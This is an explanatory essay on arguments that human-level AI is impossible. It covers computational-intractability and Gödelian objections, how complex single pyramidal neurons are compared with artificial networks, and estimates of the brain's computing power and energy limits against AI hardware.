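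Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. Van Rooij and colleagues show that their learning problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved this.

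#### The theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI system and has much better conditions than any real engineer. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists. Dr Ingenia can collect as many error-free, unbiased examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

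She also has a very low standard to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and ten of them would be human-like in a given situation. Choosing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's algorithm, A, only has to do slightly better than that. In general, it must satisfy

probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B(s) is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

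The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short and fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the program it learned on new examples. That program would beat chance if a perfect program existed and would not if none did, so she could solve the puzzle quickly. Since nobody can, no such method exists.

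Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn each ability and join the pieces, they would have a fast way to build the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by Iris van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest, criticises AI's history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

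#### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues first describe the examples as records of what people do, but their proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a fast program could generate. These include the puzzle's examples, which the researchers say have no special connection to human thought. A method might therefore learn well from human behaviour but fail on the puzzle.

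Human behaviour is full of structure that arbitrary data lack. Chess players make legal moves, and the pictures people see contain objects with edges and surfaces. Some data are impossible to learn from quickly, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can learn everything, but this doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned.

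Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Its mathematics doesn't depend on the behaviours being human, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have done this well since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

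Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations on paper, and the task may become much easier if the examples include their working. If the examples leave out a secret key, no method could predict the result, but that failure would not be interesting because no person without the key could predict it either.

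A repaired proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would also have to show that no inductive bias suits it. An inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some patterns over others when the data allow several. No bias is better than another when averaged over all possible problems, but the right one can make a particular kind of problem easy to learn. Convolutional networks learn efficiently from photographs because they are designed on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

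Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. It also undermines the claim that, because Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions, real AI must be at least as hard as the result implies. Although perfect data make her task easier, she must also cope with arbitrary data, which makes it much harder. The performance of language models is also hard to reconcile with the idea that human behaviour is as unlearnable as arbitrary data. Predicting the next word that someone wrote is a small piece of human behaviour, and models do vastly better at it than random guessing, which would be right about once in 100,000 tries with about 100,000 tokens to choose from. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer.

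None of this shows that learning to behave like a person is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

#### Whether the theorem would rule out brains

Children grow up among people, see a limited number of situations and learn to act appropriately in new ones. That would be hard to explain if no method could learn human behaviour from examples in a reasonable time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't start from nothing, because their brains suit the task. But a brain that suits the task provides an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't rule out an engineer finding a useful one too.

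Evolution also had to produce those brains. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that people are physical systems and that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. They must accept either that human language arose through an exponentially unlikely accident or that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt this than to accept such an accident.

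A rough calculation shows why evolution could not have tried every possibility. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each cell had tested a different possibility, together they would have covered the combinations of only about 133 bits, roughly what a computer needs to store a 17-letter message. Describing the situations humans face takes far more bits than that.

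An easier way out of the dilemma is to reject the premise that the problem is intractable. Evolution and childhood only have to solve the version of the learning problem that the actual world presents, not the hardest version. If that version has enough structure, brains can exist without any surprising facts about P and NP. The same structure would be available to machines, though they might need much more data or computation to use it.

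In the same paper, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by what they imply in computational terms. Many are claims about learning. Yann LeCun, for example, argued in 2022 that such models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how things work. But a large enough neural network can represent almost any function, so the open question is whether training on a feasible amount of data will produce the right one. No theorem has settled this, and answering it requires experiments.

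### Whether the mind goes beyond any algorithm

The strongest version of the claim is that no algorithm, however large or well trained, could do everything a human mind does. The philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued for this using Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if their argument is right, the mind is not a computer, and no machine can have all of a person's cognitive abilities.

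Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as sets of axioms with rules for deriving new theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel worked out how to represent formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about arithmetic can also be a statement about what a system can prove. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose rules a machine could follow, he constructed a sentence, G(F), that in effect means "this sentence has no proof in F".

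G(F) states that it has no proof in F. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this into an argument about people:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
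3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* summarizes Penrose's version, which is about the reasoner's own reasoning, as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must then also be sound, so I know that its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true. But F′ can't prove G(F′), even though it was supposed to capture my reasoning, so no such system can exist.

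#### The problem of consistency

The argument fails because Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. A machine that follows F can prove this conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that G(F) is true, someone has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency.

A person can do better than F only by having some other way to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians have one for ordinary arithmetic, because they can prove its consistency in set theory, a stronger system. But a machine that follows the rules of set theory can produce the same proof. So the person has an advantage only over a machine that uses weaker rules than the person does.

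A system that captured everything a particular person can work out would be far too complicated for anyone to inspect and see that it contains no contradiction. People can't simply vouch for their own reasoning, either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 pointing out a contradiction. Penrose's premise that "I know that I am sound" therefore assumes an ability that people have not shown they have.

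In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) goes further and argues that Gödel's theorems imply we can't prove our own consistency. Krajewski also gives general theorems showing that Lucas's reasoning would be inconsistent if he applied it systematically to every machine. Raatikainen lists other logicians and philosophers who have found such arguments flawed, including Hilary Putnam, George Boolos and Solomon Feferman.

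Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and, as Koellner stresses, did not argue that his theorems alone show that the mind can't be mechanised. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no person could ever solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not think he had proved it.

People also seem to have something like Gödel sentences. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Few would conclude from this that other people's minds are of a higher kind than Lucas's.

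Another weak point is the step from machines to formal systems. The processors that run a language model follow exact rules, but the model's output is not a list of theorems. Like people, the model makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove, but it does not prevent a fallible machine from writing a true Gödel sentence and giving good reasons for it.

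In a 2026 paper, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use similar mathematics without claiming that minds are beyond computation. They show that, under their definitions, an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as a person all at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and people who trust it assume it is accurate. These people can easily solve some problems by using the system's accuracy as a premise, but the system can't solve them without risking a false claim. The person's advantage again comes from an assumption about consistency, but here the assumption is an explicit part of the definitions, so the result doesn't depend on people knowing that their own reasoning is sound.

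Penrose also proposed that abilities beyond computation come from quantum effects inside neurons, which a future theory of gravity would explain. Nobody has found that such effects play a part in thinking. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the proposed quantum states would last less than 10⁻¹³ seconds in a warm brain, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of the proposal dispute Tegmark's assumptions.

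#### Complex systems that no model captures

Some critics reach a similar conclusion without Gödel. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because people and the processes behind their intelligence are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that their past is not a representative sample of their future. A roulette wheel produces the same mix of numbers year after year, but a friendship or an economy can change in ways unlike anything in its history.

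A common reply is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject this use of it, and they are right that the principle is not a theorem about brains. Even if it is true, we may never be able to measure a brain well enough to simulate it.

But an AI system doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if engineers must emulate the brain to reach human-level intelligence, and most automation has worked without doing so. AlphaZero plays better chess than any person without modelling a human player. Non-ergodic surroundings don't make competent behaviour impossible, because people face the same unpredictable world as machines and also cope with it by learning from a past that doesn't fully represent the future.

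Landgrebe and Smith also argue that rising benchmark scores are unreliable, partly because test questions leak into training data. This is a fair concern about many tests, but leaked questions can't explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

The table sets out how the brain compares with current AI systems on each meaning of "more complex".

| Meaning | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
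| More parts | The brain has roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters | Size is a poor guide to ability |
| Longer description | The brain's learned state probably takes at least 30 times as much space, and the genome is longer than simple training code | Noise also has a long description |
| Harder to learn from examples | Not shown | The theorem is about arbitrary data, not human behaviour |
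| Beyond any algorithm | Not shown | People can't establish their own consistency |

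## How complex a single brain cell is

Comparing the brain's synapses with a model's parameters assumes that a synapse does about as much as a weight. In an artificial neuron, each input adds its weighted amount to a total, regardless of the other inputs. In a real neuron, the effect of a synapse can depend strongly on whether its neighbours are active. If brains make much use of this, counting synapses understates the brain's complexity.

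### How dendrites combine their inputs

Pyramidal neurons, the most common neurons in the cortex, receive most of their inputs on branching dendrites. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex has 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents. (The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface inward.) Current from active synapses flows along the dendrites to the cell body, and the neuron fires if the voltage there gets high enough.

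Many of the synapses that excite a neuron have NMDA receptors, proteins with a channel that lets current into the cell. The channel opens when the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate, but at the neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions plug most of the channels. The ions come loose as the voltage rises. A common formula for the share of channels that are clear is

share = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−γV))

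V is the local voltage in millivolts, and γ sets how steeply the share rises. With γ at 0.08, a typical value, about 1 per cent of the channels are clear at −70 millivolts, near the resting voltage. The share is 13 per cent at −40 millivolts and 42 per cent at −20. One active synapse hardly changes the voltage, so its NMDA channels stay mostly plugged. When dozens of neighbouring synapses on a branch are active, each raises the voltage for the others, more channels clear, and the branch's voltage can jump, which neuroscientists call an NMDA spike.

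*Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses* summarizes earlier experiments and simulations, which found that inputs close together on one branch have little effect at first and then a steeply rising one, while inputs on different branches simply add up.

This lets a neuron do things that an artificial neuron can't. Suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch, and C and D on another. Each branch produces an NMDA spike only if both its inputs are active, and one spike is enough to make the neuron fire. The neuron then computes "(A and B) or (C and D)". For an artificial neuron to do the same, its weights for A and B would have to add up to more than its threshold, and so would those for C and D. All four weights would then add up to more than twice the threshold. But the neuron must also stay silent when only A and C are active, and when only B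 and D are, so the four weights can't add up to more than twice the threshold.

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel showed that a two-layer network predicts how fast a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron fires. The network has one unit for each of the neuron's branches and another that combines those units' outputs.

Albert Gidon and colleagues discovered another kind of spike in human dendrites, using tissue from surgical patients (reported in Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power*). *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that one input can trigger the spike, but several at once can raise the voltage so far that the channels shut down. This lets the branch compute "A or B, but not both", which is also impossible for a single artificial neuron.

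### Imitating a rat neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one pyramidal neuron. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into small compartments with up to 12 types of ion channel and calculates the voltage in each compartment. The researchers sent random impulses to the simulated cell's synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict the firing from the same impulses, millisecond by millisecond.

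The researchers scored these predictions by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correctly predicted spikes against false alarms. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so a network that always predicts silence is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond in which the neuron fired than in one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

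As a check, Beniaguev and colleagues began with the simple kind of neuron in Shiu's fly model, which just adds up its inputs, leaks and fires. A network with a single hidden unit (one between the input and the output) imitated it with an AUC of 0.997. For the detailed cell, they needed a network of seven layers with 128 units each, which reached an AUC of 0.991. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (*Neuron*, 2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

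Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also examined a single branch of a mouse neuron. The branch had nine synapses, and a network with four hidden units could imitate it. One of those units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch toward the cell body, so a single branch can distinguish a sequence of inputs from its reverse.

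Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reported that most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units. St Jules (2021) concluded in the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* that people who ignore this probably underestimate animal brains when comparing them with artificial networks. If every neuron in a human brain were equivalent to 1,000 units, the brain would be equivalent to 86 trillion units.

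That multiplication overestimates the total, because most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with no large dendritic tree. The number of layers is also hard to interpret. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's layers and its complexity "is not obvious", and that a single layer might be enough if it had vastly more units.

### The Functional Complexity Index

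The same group then compared human and rat neurons. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues kept the network fixed and measured how well it imitated each neuron. PNAS published the final version in July 2026 under a different title.

The researchers built simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from three-dimensional reconstructions of real cells. For each species, three cells came from each of four depths in the cortex: layers 2 and 3 together, layer 4, layer 5 and layer 6. Every micrometre of dendrite received one synapse that excites the cell and one that inhibits it. A neuron that fires more often might be easier or harder to predict, so they adjusted the rate of the random inputs until each cell fired about once a second.

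For each cell they ran 12,000 simulations of ten seconds, or about 1.4 days of activity. They used 10,000 of these to train a network with three layers of 128 units, and kept 1,000 to test it. They then converted the network's AUC into the Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log₁₀(100), which is 2. The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. A higher index means the neuron was harder for the network to imitate.

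The researchers' data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists each cell's published score, the lowest from three training runs. The human cells average 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, as in the preprint. The lowest human score is 0.31 and the highest rat score is 0.25, so the two groups don't overlap.

#### Dendrites and synapses

Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features of the cells' shapes and looked for those that best predicted the index. The total surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation. The number of branches between forks accounted for only 29 per cent, so it seems to matter less than total surface area.

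Combinations of features predicted the index better, but they are weaker evidence. Four features together accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, but with 58 to choose from and only 24 cells, some combination of four would probably fit well by chance. The researchers also report that 23 features explain the index completely. However, a formula with 23 adjustable coefficients and a constant can nearly always fit 24 numbers exactly, even random ones, so this result is not evidence about neurons.

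Swapping the synapses gave clearer results. The researchers took the properties of human synapses from the 2018 study *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, in which human synapses have more NMDA receptors than rat synapses and respond more steeply to voltage. With rat synapses in every cell, the human cells still scored higher than the rat cells, but by much less. Giving every cell human synapses raised scores for both species. Neither the stronger currents from the extra receptors nor the steeper response raised scores much alone, so most of the increase came from combining them.

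On one branch of a human cell with human synapses, each extra active synapse added less to the response than the one before, up to about 35 synapses. Above that number, each added more. With rat synapses, the response was roughly proportional to the number of active synapses up to about 50.

Much of the result therefore depends on measurements of human synapses, which are disputed. In 2022 Testa-Silva and colleagues reported that human neurons in layers 2 and 3 need a large amount of input to produce an NMDA spike. If living human synapses produce these spikes less readily than the simulated ones, the gap between the species would be smaller.

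#### What a difference of 0.003 means

To convert the averages back, we can rearrange the formula:

1 − AUC = 10^(2 × FCI) / 1000

This gives an AUC of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. The same small network imitated both very well, and the logarithm in the index makes the difference look larger. The human index of 0.38 is 70 per cent higher than the rat index of 0.22, but this doesn't mean that human neurons are 70 per cent more complex, because another formula that ranked the cells in the same order could give almost any percentage.

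The difference still matters. For an average human spike, the network gave about 5.8 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds a higher spike probability than the millisecond that contained the spike, compared with 2.8 for an average rat spike. Its ranking errors were therefore about twice as common for human cells. Because each cell fires only about once a second, a few such errors per second are enough to make a network miss spikes or predict ones that don't occur.

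Some of the difference may also come from the number of inputs. The researchers placed synapses at a fixed spacing, so a cell with twice as much dendrite had twice as many inputs, but the network used to predict its firing still had 128 units per layer. The extra inputs would make a larger cell harder to imitate even if its dendrites did nothing unusual with them. A count of synapses already includes those inputs, so the part of the index that comes from them is not evidence of an undercount.

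### Whether one human neuron equals a deep network

A press release about the study (Steigman, 2026, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*) says that a single human neuron has "computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network". It also says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but the researchers compared them only with rat neurons.

The neurons in the study are simulations, and Dolan (2026) notes in *The secret to human cognition* that they leave out some ion channels because scientists lack measurements of those channels in human dendrites. The simulations therefore can't produce the dendritic spikes that Gidon discovered. Discussing the rat study, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that living neurons could well be more complex than the models.

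The index also depends on the network used to imitate the cell. When Aizenbud and colleagues tested some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a score is meaningful only in relation to the network that produced it.

Most importantly, a network that imitates a neuron has to copy everything the neuron does, including behaviour that is no use to the animal. A dripping tap can be hard to predict without doing any complicated calculations. The size of the smallest network that could imitate a neuron is therefore only an upper limit on the neuron's useful computation, and we don't know that size. Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that a much smaller network than theirs might exist, and released their data so that others could look for it.

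#### A much smaller imitation

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They used the same simulated rat neuron but designed the imitator to work more like a neuron. It has about 20 memory units, each of which holds a number that gradually leaks away. With a timescale of 25 milliseconds, for example, a unit keeps 96 per cent of its value from one millisecond to the next and 37 per cent after 25 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer calculates how to change each memory from the latest inputs and the current memories. The model predicts spikes from the memories.

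The most compact version of the model first adds up the weighted inputs along each of 45 branches, so the small network receives 45 totals instead of 1,278 separate inputs.

| Model of the rat neuron | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds, leaks and fires | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Compact model with branches, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.992 |
| Compact model with branches | 8,104 | 0.992 |
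| Compact model without branches | about 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The seven-layer network is so large mainly because it has no memory. Every millisecond, it recalculates the neuron's state from a long record of recent inputs, which is like finding a bank balance by adding up every past transaction. The compact model stores the state and updates it. Over many milliseconds it still performs a long chain of calculations, but it reuses the same few thousand parameters at every step.

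The compact model is still more complex than the simple neuron, whose AUC of 0.912 is far worse. Spieler and colleagues found that the compact model's predictions became much worse when they removed the hidden layer or used fewer than about ten memory units. The model also did worse when they assigned synapses to branches without regard to which ones were neighbours in the simulated cell.

The number of parameters is the most useful result for the comparison with AI models. About 4,500 of the 8,104 parameters are the strengths of the model's synapses, which a synapse count already includes. The other 3,600 or so describe how the neuron combines its inputs. A cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses. If every neuron needed 3,600 extra parameters of its own, the parameter count for the cortex would rise by about half. If every neuron needed 10 million, as many as the seven-layer network has,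 the count would rise more than a thousandfold.

Even an increase of half may be an overestimate, because neurons of the same type could share most of these numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed that learning changes only a neuron's synapses, while the rest of the network that imitates it stays fixed. A description of the brain would then need one network for each type of neuron, plus the strengths of all the synapses. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) partly does this by training one model for all the simulated human neurons of a given genetic type. But neurons of one type differ in shape, so each neuron would still need some numbers of its own.

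Spieler and colleagues fitted only the rat neuron, and human neurons may need a larger model. A parameter count also doesn't measure how many operations a neuron performs each second. But their result removes the main reason for thinking that synapse counts understate the brain by a factor of hundreds or thousands. One neuron equals a deep network only in the weak sense that a deep network can imitate it, and a very small model with memory can imitate at least one such neuron just as well.

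### How to tell whether the brain uses this complexity

Some evidence suggests that dendrites combine their inputs in a way that suits their work. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* presents a theory of how a dendrite should combine its inputs, given the patterns of activity it normally receives. The theory correctly predicted how two types of pyramidal neuron responded when researchers stimulated chosen synapses with light. This match would be surprising if the dendrites' behaviour were only a side effect of their chemistry.

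Experiments on living animals provide more direct evidence. In 2013 Spencer Smith and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors inside single neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and the neurons became less selective about the angle of the lines they responded to. In 2016 Naoya Takahashi and colleagues altered the activity of dendrites in mice that had learned to report a touch on a whisker, which changed how strong the touch had to be for the mice to notice it. The brain therefore uses active dendrites, but neither experiment shows that a neuron needs close to seven layers of computation for these tasks.

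In a more demanding experiment, researchers would teach an animal a task in which one neuron has to respond to "(A and B) or (C and D)", and check whether the neuron learns this by grouping the right synapses on the same branch. They would also have to show that the neuron computes the response itself, because a circuit of simpler neurons could compute it and pass on the result. Wiring diagrams that include recordings of activity, such as the one from the mouse visual cortex, could help by showing whether inputs that are often active together tend to be neighbours on a branch.

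Engineers can also test the value of complex units by building networks from them. Segev has called for AI developers to replace their simple units with deep ones, but Zador told Quanta Magazine that whether this would bring any computational advantage is "an open question". Spieler and colleagues tested their compact neuron on Pathfinder-X, a task in which a model receives an image one pixel at a time and must determine whether a path connects two dots. With about 100,000 parameters, it was right 77 per cent of the time, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. Two multilayer networks designed for such long sequences, with about 600,000 parameters each, reached 88 and 98 per cent. Complex units can be useful, but simpler ones in a well-designed network may do as well or better.

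Large dendrites might also benefit the brain by shaping how neurons connect, which has little to do with computation inside the cell. *Of mice and men* reconstructs the networks that human and mouse neurons would form in cortical layers 2 and 3. The human networks are more complex even though the neurons are further apart, and the study attributes this to the shape of human dendrites, which are denser around the cell body. If this is the main advantage of human dendrites, a map of the synapses would already capture much of the extra complexity.

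## The brain's computing power and energy use compared with AI hardware

The number of synapses limits how much a brain can store, but how much it computes also depends on how often those synapses pass on signals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

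Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. The brain has no FLOP/s of its own to measure, because neurons don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers. He compares the estimate to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

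### Synapses, firing rates and operations

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate of what it would take to model the signals between neurons:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Low values: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

High values: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 impulses per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some earlier writers assumed about 100 impulses per second, a rate that a busy neuron can reach but that the brain could not sustain in all its neurons. Recorded rates are often higher than Lennie's estimate, probably because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

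The low value of one FLOP per signal assumes that an arriving impulse adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial network also multiplies each input by a weight, but an impulse is either present or absent, so no multiplication is needed. The high value of 100 accounts for complications. For example, the effect of a real signal rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this.

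The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits into the same range, though he counts it among the largest uncertainties. Brains also use slower chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, which spread to whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Carlsmith expects these signals to affect what the brain does but add little to the total.

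Dendrites could raise the estimate. Carlsmith notes that if every neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the estimate for the brain would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The compact model by Spieler and colleagues, published three years later, makes this much less likely. It has about 3,600 parameters for combining inputs and uses each roughly once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That comes to about seven million FLOP/s per neuron. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, the total is about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range.

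Simulating the brain in more detail would take much more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation would need from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. Reproducing the brain's abilities doesn't require following every molecule, just as you can do a calculator's sums without simulating its electrons. Carlsmith's estimate includes a process inside a cell only if it changes the signals the cell sends.

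### Scaling up from a part that machines can imitate

Another way to estimate the total is to take the computing power needed to replicate one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do the same with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, volume, neurons or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

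In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of his report, Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. But these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

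Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, which makes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The classifier is worse than a person in several ways, so he multiplied by 100. He then assumed that this kind of recognition takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons:

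10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls the two assumed numbers "very made-up". With other plausible choices, he gets results anywhere from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, so the agreement with the estimate from synapses is weak evidence.

### The energy limit on erasing information

Physics provides a rough ceiling. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 in both cases. The laws that govern its particles don't allow two different pasts to merge completely, so the difference between them has to pass into the surroundings, where it shows up as heat. The minimum energy is

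E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing 20 joules by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, the most the brain could perform if it used all its energy on them. A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases several bits, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. With the multiplication circuits engineers use now, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

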